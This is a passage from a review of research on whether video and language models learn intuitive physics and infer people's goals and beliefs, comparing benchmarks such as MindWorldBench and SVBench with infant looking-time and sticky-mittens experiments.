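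The preferences work like a running count. Suppose an agent has gone to object A $n_A$ times and to object B $n_B$ times, and the observer started out as if it had already seen $\alpha$ visits to each. The probability that the agent will choose A next is

$$P(\text{A next}) = \frac{n_A + \alpha}{n_A + n_B + 2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the probability is 1/2 before the first trial, 2/3 after one visit to A, and 9/10 after eight. For a new agent, the probability starts again at 1/2, so its choice of B is less surprising than the same choice by the familiar agent. If barriers enclose A, the model removes A from the possible goals and predicts that the agent will choose B.

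The model scores an ending by how much it changes the model's estimates of the agent's goal and efficiency. If the probability that the goal is A starts at 0.9 and falls almost to 0 because the agent heads for B, the shift is about 0.9. If the agent goes to A, the shift is only about 0.1. The model also checks whether any step was hard to explain at all. It combines the three measures so that a high value on any of them makes the ending implausible. For example, a detour to the only object in the scene doesn't change the estimate of the agent's goal, but it does change the estimate of its efficiency.

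| Task | Video transformer, % correct | Bayesian model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| Several agents | 49.1 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| Inefficient agent | 29.5 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental action | 92.6 | 98.5 |

The designers built in most of the knowledge the model needed to achieve these scores, including that agents have preferences and plan, which moves are possible, how much effort each takes, and how keys open locks. They also gave it the exact position of every shape, so it didn't have to find the shapes in the video. The model inferred each agent's preferences and efficiency from the eight familiarisation trials, and the researchers tuned a few weights on artificial episodes. Its success shows that inverse planning is enough to solve these tasks when the contents of the scene and the rules of the world are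 already supplied, but it provides little evidence about whether a network could learn to do this from video.

AGENT, a benchmark that Tianmin Shu and colleagues released in the same year as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, led to a similar contrast. Two of its four scenarios, on goal preferences and efficient action, resemble the two tasks that infants passed. In the third, part of the scene is hidden, and the observer should infer an obstacle from an agent's detour. The fourth concerns the trade-off between effort and reward, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with barriers, ramps and gaps.

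Shu and colleagues checked the expected answers against adults' ratings, and compared a Bayesian inverse-planning model with a neural network designed to model other agents. They concluded that to reach human-level performance, a model needs some representation of how agents plan, which can be either learned or built in. Gandhi and colleagues note that a network that predicts agents' moves did better on AGENT than on their own benchmark. They think this is because AGENT's training and test episodes are more alike, so high scores there are weaker evidence that a network has learned something general.

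### Beliefs and helpers in the same grid world

A transformer can learn some of this with much less help. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict the pixels of the next frame, without specifying which shape was the agent. It got 73.7 per cent of the original preference pairs right, using only one familiarisation trial. Predicting video was therefore enough for the model to connect an agent with the object that agent had chosen before, at least in animations this simple.

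The model also used a shortcut on instrumental actions. It predicted that the green barrier would fade before the agent had reached the lock, probably because it had learned after how many frames the barrier usually fades. In the test, the agent has further to travel, and the model scored 21.4 per cent on the pairs where the barrier sometimes blocks the object. On the inefficient-agent task, by contrast, it scored 80.4 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent for Hein and Diepold's transformer. Two networks of the same general type can end up with opposite expectations about the same agents, so neither result is strong evidence about transformers in general.

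Li and colleagues also added eight tasks with more than one moving shape, and twelve new sets of training episodes. Their transformer did poorly on most of the new tasks:

| Task | Expected ending | % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-moving shape | It goes to the object it chose before, in its new place | 40.8 |
| Shape pushed by a spinner | It goes to the old place | 53.5 |
| Imitation | An agent copies the one it had approached earlier | 38.6 |
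| Imitation with a possible other motive | The same, but the movement could also be aimed at an object | 50.2 |
| Helping | An agent approaches the one that cleared its path | 60.7 |
| Hindering | An agent approaches a bystander and not the one that blocked it | 58.3 |
| True belief | An agent goes to the room where it saw an object moved | 97.5 |
| False belief | An agent goes to the room where it last saw an object, which has since moved | 2.4 |

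The results on belief are the easiest to interpret. In both tasks, a second agent moves an object from one room to another while the first agent either watches or is away. The transformer almost always predicted that the first agent would go to the object's real location, whether or not that agent had seen the move. An observer who takes the teleological stance, which ignores beliefs, would make the same prediction. So would a network that had learned only that agents end up at objects. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may instead have failed to learn that the grey screens block an agent's view.

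The 2.4 per cent does not show that the transformer falls short of infants, because attempts to replicate infants' success on false-belief tests have had mixed results, and Li and colleagues report no infants' results for their own animations. The preference and efficiency tasks have much better support as standards for comparison.

The pixel-based score may also understate what the transformer learned about helping and hindering. In one hindering episode, the transformer correctly predicted which agent the main one would approach but drew it at the wrong corner, which a pixel comparison counts as an error.

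### Adding physics to the inference

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called PHASE in which, unlike in these grid worlds, an agent's strength matters and two agents can struggle over the same object. Its 500 animations show two agents of varying size and strength in a simulated physical world with walls, discs and four landmarks. Each agent has one of 36 possible goals, such as moving a disc to a landmark or keeping the other agent away from one.

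PHASE is a test for adults and doesn't measure surprise. After watching an animation, a viewer picks each agent's goal from a list and says whether the two agents are friendly, neutral or adversarial. On the 100 test animations, 200 people identified 78 per cent of the goals and 89 per cent of the relationships.

The researchers' own model, SIMPLE, tries out explanations by simulating them. Each hypothesis $h$ specifies both agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths. A planner chooses actions that fit the hypothesis, and a physics engine works out what those actions would cause. SIMPLE then compares the simulated positions, $\hat{s}^t$, with those in the animation, $s^t$:

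$$P(s \mid h) = e^{-\beta \sum_t \| s^t - \hat{s}^t \|}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how heavily the model penalises a mismatch between a hypothesis's simulation and the animation. A closer match makes the hypothesis more probable. The model revises its hypotheses many times, concentrating on the stretches where the simulation and the animation differ most.

A tug-of-war shows why simulating physics helps. When two agents pull one disc towards different landmarks, all three shapes move together, much as they would if the agents were carrying the disc as a team. SocialGNN, a neural network that Ying and colleagues trained on labelled PHASE animations, often mistook these contests for cooperation and never classified a competing pair as adversarial. SIMPLE classified 91 per cent of these relationships correctly, because a simulation of two cooperating agents doesn't reproduce the jerky movement of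 a tug-of-war. It identified the competitors' exact goals correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people.

In the other three types of scene, SIMPLE identified goals about as accurately as people did. Its uncertainty also correlated with theirs, at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while the correlations for the alternatives were all below 0.6. One alternative, an inverse-planning model without the physics, often correctly identified two agents as unrelated, but it identified only 35 per cent of their goals in such scenes. It couldn't take into account whether an agent was strong enough to push a disc, which can affect what the agent's goal appears to be.

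Gemini 2.5 Pro, another alternative, did poorly but is now out of date. The comparison also favoured SIMPLE, which received the exact path of every shape and needed no training because its designers had supplied a planner and a physics engine suited to this flat world.

SIMPLE is also slow because each judgement takes many simulations. Ying and colleagues doubt that people do that much work when they recognise a chase at a glance, and they propose training a network to reproduce SIMPLE's conclusions directly. The network would learn from examples, but these would come from a model whose designers had already specified what goals are and how agents pursue them.

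## Do large video models capture what people want and believe?

Networks trained on animated shapes learned some regularities in how agents choose objects and get around barriers. Larger models have been trained on huge amounts of ordinary video, in which people are often trying to get something done. A network that predicts such video well may have learned something about people's goals.

### Predicting the next action in a kitchen

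Assran and colleagues tested how well a probe on V-JEPA 2 could predict what a person would do next. They used Epic-Kitchens-100, which contains 100 hours of cooking in 45 kitchens, filmed from the cook's point of view. Each action in the videos has one of 3,568 labels, such as "wash sink". V-JEPA 2 receives a clip that ends one second before an action starts.

V-JEPA 2 does not output action labels, so the researchers trained an attentive probe on labelled clips. The probe received the encoder's output for the clip and the predictor's output for the moment one second later, and ranked the possible actions. An answer counted as correct if the right action was among the top five. The researchers averaged the results over types of action, so rare actions counted as much as common ones.

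The best version of V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for the previous best system, which uses a language model and is about eight times larger. Larger V-JEPA 2 models scored higher, rising from 32.7 per cent with 300 million parameters to 38.0 per cent with a billion.

In one clip, someone is rinsing a sponge at a sink. The probe's top prediction, "wash sink", was correct, and its other predictions included "turn on water" and "clean wall". In another clip, the prediction failed because the cook was holding a package of tea, and the probe's predictions included "put down spices package".

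These guesses are sensible, but they could come from knowing what the cook wants or only from knowing which actions tend to follow which in kitchens. The sponge, the sink and the tap already narrow the choice, and the cook's hand may be moving toward the object a second before the action starts. The probe has also learned from many labelled examples what usually comes next, so some of the knowledge may be in the probe rather than in V-JEPA 2.

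The infant experiments avoid this problem by changing the scene so that the same goal requires a different movement. A kitchen version might show a cook about to wash a dirty cup for tea when someone hands over a clean one. An observer who attributes a goal to the cook should stop expecting the cook to wash the dirty cup, while an observer who has learned only kitchen routines should still expect it. Epic-Kitchens has no matched clips of this kind.

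Accuracy also falls when the probe has to predict more than a second ahead. Knowing the cook's goal should be especially useful for these predictions, because the hands no longer show what the cook will do next. However, more can happen in a longer interval, so the drop is weak evidence for or against the model representing the cook's goal.

Multimodal language models can be better at identifying a person's goal than at predicting what the person will do next. In *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) asked such models multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. With enough context, most models identified the person's goal more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 90 per cent for people. On questions about the person's next actions, the best models scored a little over 50 per cent and people scored 77 per cent. The wrong options in these questions were actions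 that would also have served the person's goal, so knowing the goal was not enough to pick the right one. The models are now old, but the difference between the two kinds of question doesn't depend on how good the models were.

V-JEPA 2 can also help a robot pursue a goal, but this doesn't require the model to infer one. In Assran and colleagues' robot experiments, a person supplies the goal as a picture, and the program searches for arm movements whose predicted result resembles it. The robot completed the pick-and-place task with a cup in 80 per cent of trials.

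### Social scenes without an ending

Video generators can face a test closer to the infant experiments because they have to generate what the people in a scene do. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight generators on scenes adapted from psychology. One prompt describes a woman who repeatedly fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy watches nearby. The prompt leaves out what the boy does next. If the generated boy passes her the pen, the video shows what psychologists call instrumental helping.

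Peng and colleagues started with thirty classic experiments and kept the fifteen that would fit into a five-to-ten-second clip. Language models wrote nine prompts for each experiment, three at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 135. The harder prompts contain fewer cues, such as a look or a pointing finger. A separate program checked the prompts for phrases like "decides to help" and for anything that gave away the expected outcome.

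Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered five yes-or-no questions about each video: whether it showed the intended psychological phenomenon, followed the prompt, depicted socially plausible behavior, showed gaze and gestures clearly, and was visually stable. The score is the percentage of yes answers. The first four models in the table are closed and the last four are open.

| Model | All 15 tasks | Detour reaching | Instrumental helping | Helping based on what someone can see |
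|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6 | 68.6 | 62.2 | 84.4 |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
| Hailuo 02 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 42.2 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 42.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 35.6 | 33.3 |
| LongCat-Video | 39.2 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.8 | 31.4 | 31.1 | 24.4 |
| LTX-1.0 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 24.4 | 17.8 |

Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 scored well ahead of the other models overall, and both got full marks for scenes in which someone responds to another person's distress. They scored lower on instrumental helping, where Hailuo 02 did better than either. But each helping score is based on only 45 answers, from nine prompts with five questions each, and Hailuo's lead over Sora is just three answers.

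The scores also aren't the percentage of videos in which people did the expected thing, because they include credit for following the prompt and looking stable. A video in which the boy just goes on watching and doesn't help the woman could still get 40 per cent for meeting those two criteria. When Peng and colleagues asked people to rate a sample of 160 videos, the raters were stricter than Gemini about the psychological phenomenon and the social behaviour, and more lenient about everything else. So Sora 2 Pro's characters may have behaved as expected less often than its score of 79.6 per cent suggests.

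A generator could earn full marks without inferring the woman's goal if it had learned only that children pick up things from the floor near them. To test this, researchers could write a matched prompt in which the woman deliberately pushes the pen further under the table. A boy who understood what she wanted would leave it there. Detour reaching has a similar problem, since people in videos nearly always go round obstacles. Gergely and colleagues' experiment with the jumping circle was informative because they took the block away and checked whether infants still expected the jump. SVBench changes the number of cues in a scene but has no matched prompts of this kind.

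With cues removed from the prompts, Kling and Hailuo did worse, as expected, but Sora 2 Pro's score rose from 73.8 on the easy prompts to 79.4 on the hard ones, and Veo 3.1 improved too. Peng and colleagues attribute these gains to stronger social reasoning. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the generator has to fit more into the same few seconds when a prompt has more cues, so it has more to get wrong.

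*SVBench* provides no good evidence about whether video models capture beliefs. The abstract of its first version, from December 2025, said that models "systematically fail" in belief reasoning. A later abstract drops the phrase, but the paper's conclusion still makes a similar claim about even the strongest models. The published scores can't support that claim, because all five experiments on mental states, including the classic story of the moved toy, are in the group that Peng and colleagues considered too long for current generators. The paper refers readers to the supplement for results on these long tasks, but the supplement's introduction lists only selection criteria, the division into short and long tasks, and implementation details.

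Of the short tasks, helping based on what someone can see comes closest to testing belief. Sora 2 Pro scored 84.4 on it, which doesn't look like systematic failure.

### Prompts that state a belief but no action

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether video models capture beliefs. It has 372 pictures with two prompts each. The model receives a picture as the video's first frame and a prompt that describes a character's mental state without mentioning any action.

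Suppose the picture shows a man in front of two drawers, with his keys visible in the left one. One prompt could say he believes the keys are in the left drawer, and the other that he believes they are in the right. In a correct pair of videos, he opens the drawer named in each prompt. Other prompts vary what the character wants or has noticed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the character performed the action that fits the mental state. Li and colleagues define intention accuracy as the percentage of prompts on which the character did so. On a sample of 100 videos, Gemini agreed with the majority of ten human experts 92 per cent of the time. It also judged whether the scene stayed consistent with the facts. If the man opens the right-hand drawer and the keys have moved there to match his belief, the video should fail this second test.

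| Model | Intention accuracy, % | Consistent with the facts, % | Common-sense plausibility, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 4.0 |
| Kling V3 | 47.2 | 66.3 | 4.2 |
| Wan 2.6 | 39.0 | 59.9 | 4.3 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 29.3 | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 28.7 | 54.0 | 4.4 |
| CogVideoX | 27.7 | 54.2 | 4.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 | 4.5 |
| LongCat-Video | 22.2 | 65.1 | 4.6 |
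| Runway Gen-4 | 18.6 | 49.4 | 3.9 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 13.0 | 32.5 | 3.8 |
| LTX-2.3 | 11.9 | 58.7 | 4.5 |

Several of these generators already have successors, so the scores don't reflect the best systems at the end of 2026. They still show that a video can look sensible while the person in it does the wrong thing. LongCat-Video had the highest plausibility rating but one of the lower intention accuracies.

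Li and colleagues identify a common error they call omniscient bias, in which characters act on facts they have no way of knowing. The man opens the left drawer after both prompts, because that is where the keys are. The grid-world transformer from Li, Yasuda and colleagues made much the same mistake when it sent agents to an object's real location whether or not the agents had seen it move.

This bias can't explain the lowest scores. A generator that always sent the man to the real location of his keys would get one prompt in each pair right, and score about 50 per cent. One that picked a drawer at random would score about the same. To score 12 or 13 per cent, a generator must usually show neither of the two relevant actions, or choose the wrong one remarkably often. The first is much more likely. The man may just stand there, which intention accuracy counts as a failure. Low scores therefore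 partly measure how often a generator fails to start an action that the prompt doesn't specify.

By the same reasoning, Veo 3.1's score is more impressive than it looks. If the two prompts in each pair call for different actions, a generator that ignores the mental state should average at most 50 per cent. Veo scored 59.5 per cent over 744 prompts, and 58.3 per cent on those about beliefs, even though inaction counted against it. It must have responded to the stated mental state at least some of the time.

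If a prompt says a man believes his keys are in the right-hand drawer, a video model might show him opening it only because the prompt mentions the drawer, without reasoning about his belief. A useful control would be a prompt that says he doesn't know there are keys in the left-hand drawer. That prompt mentions the left-hand drawer but gives him no reason to open it.

Results for complete pairs would show how consistent the generators are. Li and colleagues report some, but these are inconclusive because a few models' results are higher than their overall accuracies allow.

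### Why the two benchmarks give different pictures

Three generators were tested on both benchmarks. Veo 3.1 scored 72.4 on SVBench and 59.5 on MindWorldBench, Wan 2.2 scored 48.3 and 28.7, and LongCat-Video scored 39.2 and 22.2. The ranking is the same on both, but all three scored lower on MindWorldBench.

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. SVBench gives credit for a stable picture and for following the prompt, whereas intention accuracy depends on a single action. MindWorldBench is also harder because its starting picture can show the generator something the character doesn't know. SVBench uses only text, so no picture of the keys can conflict with the character's belief.

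The tests also require different inferences. In MindWorldBench, the prompt gives the belief or desire and the generator must work out the action, which is ordinary planning. In SVBench's helping scenes, the prompt gives the woman's actions, and the boy can only help if the generator produces behaviour that fits her unstated goal, which is closer to inverse planning. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. Neither benchmark uses Woodward's method of showing a person choosing between two objects several times and then moving the objects.

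### Knowledge of people that comes from text

Both benchmarks have a more serious problem as tests of what a model has learned from video, because generators that take written prompts also have other sources of information about people.

One source is the language model that rewrites prompts for Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably supplied some of Veo 3's correct answers to puzzles, such as simple sudokus. In the scene with the pen, a rewriter could add that the boy crouches, picks up the pen and hands it to the woman, so the video model would only have to show what the prompt describes.

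For mazes, Wiedemer and colleagues' check was to test a language model on its own. This check is less useful for social scenes, because a language model can easily guess that the boy will help. Li and colleagues don't mention prompt rewriting, and the main SVBench paper reports no comparison with rewriting turned off. If the commercial services rewrote prompts and the open models received them unchanged, rewriting could also explain part of the gap between the two groups.

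Text would still influence the generator with the rewriter turned off. A generator needs a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into numbers the video network can use, and developers often choose one already trained on a lot of text. Captions in the training data also influence the generator. If a video's caption says that a man is looking for his keys, the generator can learn which movements go with "looking for" without inferring his goal from the movements.

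Language models know enough about people for this to be a concern. In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 short scenes. Each model had to choose a character's most likely next action from six options. In one of the paper's illustrations, someone moves a woman's mug into a cabinet while she looks away, so predicting where she will reach requires accounting for her outdated belief about where the mug is.

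When the models answered directly, they averaged 63.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, compared with 98.5 for people. Fei and Zhao then made the models work in stages. A model first wrote down the physical facts and each character's mental state, then what the character in question could see and know. For each option, it predicted how the action would change the physical scene and the characters' mental states, and rated the result. This raised the average to 87.9. Without the record of mental states, the average was 75.8, and without the record of physical facts, it was 71.4.

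Fei and Zhao conclude that explicitly modelling mental states is essential for predicting what people will do, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They removed one part of a procedure whose later stages depend on it, which would probably do some harm even if predicting people didn't require modelling mental states. Better evidence is that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the full procedure added 26.4 points on scenes about relations between people but only 14.0 on scenes about objects and resources.

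None of the eight models generates video. Only 28 of the scenes were videos, and the models received these as selected frames with a transcript of the sound. The study therefore can't show whether video generators understand beliefs. It does show that a language model may be able to supply the right action before a generator produces any video. MindWorldBench's low scores suggest this doesn't happen reliably in practice, either because the rewriter doesn't spell out the action or because the generator doesn't carry it out.

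*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) also finds part of the mechanism for tracking beliefs in the middle layers of language models, where components signal whether a character's belief has diverged from the facts. The paper describes this mechanism as a general detector of divergence that isn't specific to minds.

Models that combine language and vision do less well when they must rely on movement alone. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, tested them on short clips of children, mostly with their caregivers, using labels that annotators had made with the sound off. The best model was more accurate than people on the setting, the child's age and the main activity (88.5 per cent against 82.1). But no model scored above 62.0 per cent on questions about shared attention, where people scored 93.2.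 On questions about the consequence of someone's action, the best model scored 59.6 per cent and people 94.0. The commercial models tested were small versions, so larger ones might do better. Still, the results fit the suspicion that much of what these models have learned about people came from text.

V-JEPA 2 learned without captions or any other language, so its internal activity can't contain knowledge borrowed from text, but the kitchen test doesn't separate goals from routines. Tests of the generators come closer to measuring goals and beliefs, but their results mix the influence of video with that of text. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving a generator two opening clips with the same neutral prompt. In one, the man watches someone move his keys, and in the other, he is out of the room when they are moved. Any difference in which drawer he opens would have to come from the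 video.

### Looking for goals inside a video model

Some researchers argue, based on how video models are designed, that these models don't represent minds. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes traditional world models as dealing with physical attributes such as space and motion, and as inadequate for social intelligence. Fei and Zhao point out that video generators don't, by default, have explicit variables for a person's false beliefs or private intentions.

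That is a fair description of how engineers build these systems, but it doesn't settle what the networks learn. Video generators also have no explicit variable for whether an event is physically plausible, yet *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that probes could often read plausibility from their activity. A network could in principle learn to encode goals in the same way, if doing so helped it predict what people do.

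Work on the internal activity of large video models has mostly focused on physics. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, for example, alters VideoMAE's activity for physical concepts but not for goals. A probe for goals would have to distinguish what a person is trying to achieve from where their body is heading, and the two usually coincide.

A video model that anticipates future frames could easily be mistaken for one that represents people's goals. *Video-Mirai* (2026) presents a generator that produces video in successive chunks and is trained to anticipate later ones. To test this foresight, the developers trained a small decoder to reconstruct a future frame from the generator's activity during the current chunk. The decoder produced a recognisable future frame for Video-Mirai, but something closer to the current frame for an ordinary generator.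 When the developers continued the same video four times from different random noise, the decoded frame looked like an average of the four continuations.

So a generator's activity can contain information about what will happen, including the layout of the scene and how things will move. But suppose a woman is reaching towards a bear, and her hand ends up on it in all four continuations. The decoded frame would show this whether the network had encoded the bear as her goal or had only extended the path of her hand.

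Researchers could adapt Woodward's design to tell these apart. They could show a model several clips in which the woman chooses the bear over a ball, then swap the toys and stop the video before she moves. A probe trained on other people and toys would have to identify the bear as her likely choice, even though she had always moved towards the place where the ball is now. If it succeeded, the researchers could alter the pattern it had found so that it indicated the ball, and put a barrier in front of the ball. The model should then generate a hand that reaches round the barrier if it uses the pattern as a goal, or one that goes straight towards the barrier if the pattern encodes only a direction of movement.

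## Is watching video enough to learn physics and goals?

Researchers have found some intuitive physics in video models, but much weaker evidence that the models attribute goals to agents. More video might close the gap, or video might lack some of the information models need. There are roughly three positions on this question.

The most optimistic view is that a network trained to predict enough varied video will learn whatever regularities help it predict, including how objects and people behave. Others think a learner needs some structure from the start, such as a tendency to divide scenes into objects, which is close to the theory of core knowledge. Still others think a learner must also act. Wu and colleagues note that video provides rich training material without labels, but that the actions and physical states behind it are often unobserved. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, for example,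 transformers learned when the green barrier usually disappears, but not that the key removes it. A learner that could leave the key in place would soon notice that the barrier didn't disappear.

### How much video V-JEPA needs

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA on parts of HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials that would take about 15 years to watch. Every model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video during training, so models with less footage went through it more times. The smallest part was 0.1 per cent of the collection, or 128 hours. A model trained on this alone still got more than 70 per cent of IntPhys pairs right for every concept.

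V-JEPA's performance depended heavily on the kind of video it was trained on. It performed almost at chance after training on about 200,000 clips, each a few seconds long, of people doing simple things such as throwing or uncovering an object. Together, these clips probably contain more footage than the 128 hours of tutorials. When the researchers cut down the tutorials, keeping a few complete videos tended to work better than keeping a short stretch from the middle of every video. This suggests that V-JEPA benefits more from varied movement within a scene than from a large number of scenes.

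Garrido and colleagues conclude that a general learning principle can produce intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. As a claim about networks, this is well supported for object permanence, since nobody built the concept of an object into V-JEPA. It is less so for solidity, on which V-JEPA showed no reliable gain from training. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have to interact with objects to learn how they affect each other.

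The result is weaker evidence about infants. It shows that a network can learn object permanence from video, but it doesn't show that babies learn it that way, and the training was very unlike a baby's experience. The smallest dataset contains less than a week of footage, but the model went through it about two thousand times.

### Video from a child's point of view

Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on video closer to what children see. Their dataset, SAYCam, has 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three children wore on their heads for about two hours a week, between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They compared this model with three others on IntPhys 2:

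| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | VideoMix22M, more than 1.7 million hours | 52 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam, 472 hours | 53 |
| V-JEPA | HowTo100M, 128 hours | 54 |

They conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggest adding information about a learner's own movements. BabyView, a newer collection of children's recordings, includes motion-sensor readings.

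The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. All four models score close to chance, so the comparison can't show which kind of video is best, or whether more of it would help. Objects in IntPhys 2 also stay hidden for longer than V-JEPA can usefully retain information about them, and a model with that limitation would fail whatever video it was trained on. The models differ in size as well as in training.

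The last model in the table, which Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of tutorials, scored over 70 per cent on IntPhys and 54 per cent on IntPhys 2, so the two papers disagree mainly because they used different tests. Running the SAYCam model on the original IntPhys would be more informative. A score above 70 per cent would suggest that video from a child's viewpoint is about as useful as tutorials, and a score near 50 would suggest that the tutorials contain something the child's-view video lacks.

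Su and colleagues acknowledge that 472 hours is only a small part of what a child sees. They propose that learners need to act, which could explain the poor scores, but they didn't train a model on movement data to test this.

### Supplying the objects in advance

The best controlled evidence for built-in structure comes from an older paper, *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022), which compared networks that represented objects separately with networks that didn't. Its model, PLATO, receives each frame of a simulated video with its object masks. One network turns each object into a list of 16 numbers. Another predicts each object's next list, taking into account how the objects affect each other.

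The comparison models, called "flat" models, used a single list of numbers for the whole scene. The larger one's list had 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object lists combined, and its predictor had about four million more adjustable weights than PLATO's.

Piloto and colleagues made the impossible test clips by cutting up possible ones and joining the pieces at a frame they shared. Every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames therefore appears in both kinds of clip. This rules out the sudden visual jumps that still-image networks seem to detect in other benchmarks.

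| Concept | PLATO, % correct | Larger flat model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89 | 71 |
| Inertia | 73 | 69 |
| Object persistence | 68 | 51 |
| Solidity | 72 | 50 |
| Objects keep their properties | 66 | 49 |

The flat model did fairly well on continuity and inertia, though its results varied a lot between training runs, and it was at chance on the other three concepts. PLATO beat chance on all five. It also passed two versions of the drawbridge test without further training, scoring 79 and 97 per cent, although its training videos contained no drawbridges.

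PLATO showed no expectations before its predictor was trained, so dividing the scene into objects wasn't enough on its own. But PLATO needed only 28 hours of video to reach an average of 75 per cent. In preliminary work, object-based models had a much smaller advantage over flat models when the training events resembled the test events. Piloto and colleagues therefore suspect that object representations mainly help a network generalise to events unlike those it has seen. The small diffusion models of Kang and colleagues failed at this kind of generalisation.

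The simulator supplied PLATO's object masks and matched each object from one frame to the next. So the experiment shows that a small network learns physics more easily once something else has found the objects. It doesn't show that the ability to find objects has to be built in. A network might learn that from video too, and V-JEPA did well on IntPhys without masks. Piloto and colleagues present PLATO as evidence that visual learning can produce physical concepts, provided object representations are available.

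### Infants in sticky mittens

The best evidence that a learner must act to understand goals comes from infants. Three-month-olds can't yet reach for a toy and pick it up, and they didn't pass Woodward's two-toy test in the earlier studies. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave 30 three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens. For 200 seconds, the infants could pick up a small Velcro-covered bear and ball just by batting at them.

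Half of the infants used the mittens before Woodward's test and half afterwards. The actor in the test wore a similar mitten. Of the 15 infants who practised first, 11 looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy than when she reached to a new place for the same toy. Only 4 of the 15 who had not yet practised did so. Among those who practised first, the infants who had spent more time touching a toy while looking at it reacted more strongly to the change of toy (a correlation of 0.57). Time spent only looking at the toys made no reliable difference.

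The infants could have learned from seeing a mitten stick to a toy, whoever was wearing it. To test this, Gerson and Woodward, in *Learning from their own actions*, had 30 infants practice and another 30 watch. Practice had an effect that watching did not. *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a review by van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), lists six independent samples in which training changed how infants perceived other people's actions, but one should not count because its infants received no training. The review also finds that the effect doesn't carry over to unfamiliar toys, and that the evidence that mittens improve infants' own reaching is weak. This is a problem for the usual explanation, that infants understand reaches better because they have become better at reaching.

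The untrained sample comes from Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*. They suspected that three-month-olds already understand something about goals but are confused when someone picks things up, because an onlooker can't see how a grip lifts a ball. Sticky mittens might help only because they turn a grasp into simple contact.

Across five experiments, they showed 152 infants videos of a person reaching in an arc over a barrier to a ball. The barrier then disappeared, and the person reached either in the same arc, which was now a needless detour, or straight to the ball. The table gives average looking times in the first three experiments:

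| What infants saw before the test | Needless arc | Straight reach |
|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand reached over the barrier and picked up the ball | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| A bare hand reached over the barrier and picked up the ball | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| A gloved hand reached over the barrier and touched the ball, which lit up | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| A gloved hand made the same reach with the barrier out of the way, and the ball lit up | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |

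The first difference was not reliable, and the second was barely reliable. The third was much clearer, and the last row shows that infants don't simply prefer to watch arcs. In the remaining experiments, the hand stopped slightly short of the ball, which lit up half a second later. Infants had no preference in this case, so they seem to have been responding to an action that changed something.

These infants expected efficient reaches before they could reach for anything themselves, which is strong evidence that learners don't need practice at an action to understand it. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* makes a similar point about older infants, who understand jumping over a barrier long before they can jump. But the experiments by Liu and colleagues don't show where the expectation comes from. Three-month-olds have spent weeks watching people, so they could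 have learned it from observation, or it could be innate.

The two sets of findings also concern different abilities. The infants tested by Liu and colleagues knew something about how people pursue a goal when only one object is present, while Woodward's test measures whether infants recognize which of two objects a person is after. Practice may still help with recognizing which object a person is after. In an earlier mittens experiment (Skerry, Carey and Spelke, 2013, *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*), trained infants looked longer when a person reached in a needless arc, even though their practice involved no barriers. They must have already had some idea of efficiency, or learned it from something other than the mittens.

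### Why behaviour doesn't determine goals

Learning goals from video poses a problem that learning physics doesn't. Two people who disagree about whether a ball is still behind a screen can lower the screen and check. But they can agree about everything a person does, and would do in other situations, and still disagree about what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a simple model of an agent. The agent has a reward function $R$, which says how good each action is in each situation. It also has a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, a complete rule for what to do. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out the other two:

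$$p(R) = \pi$$

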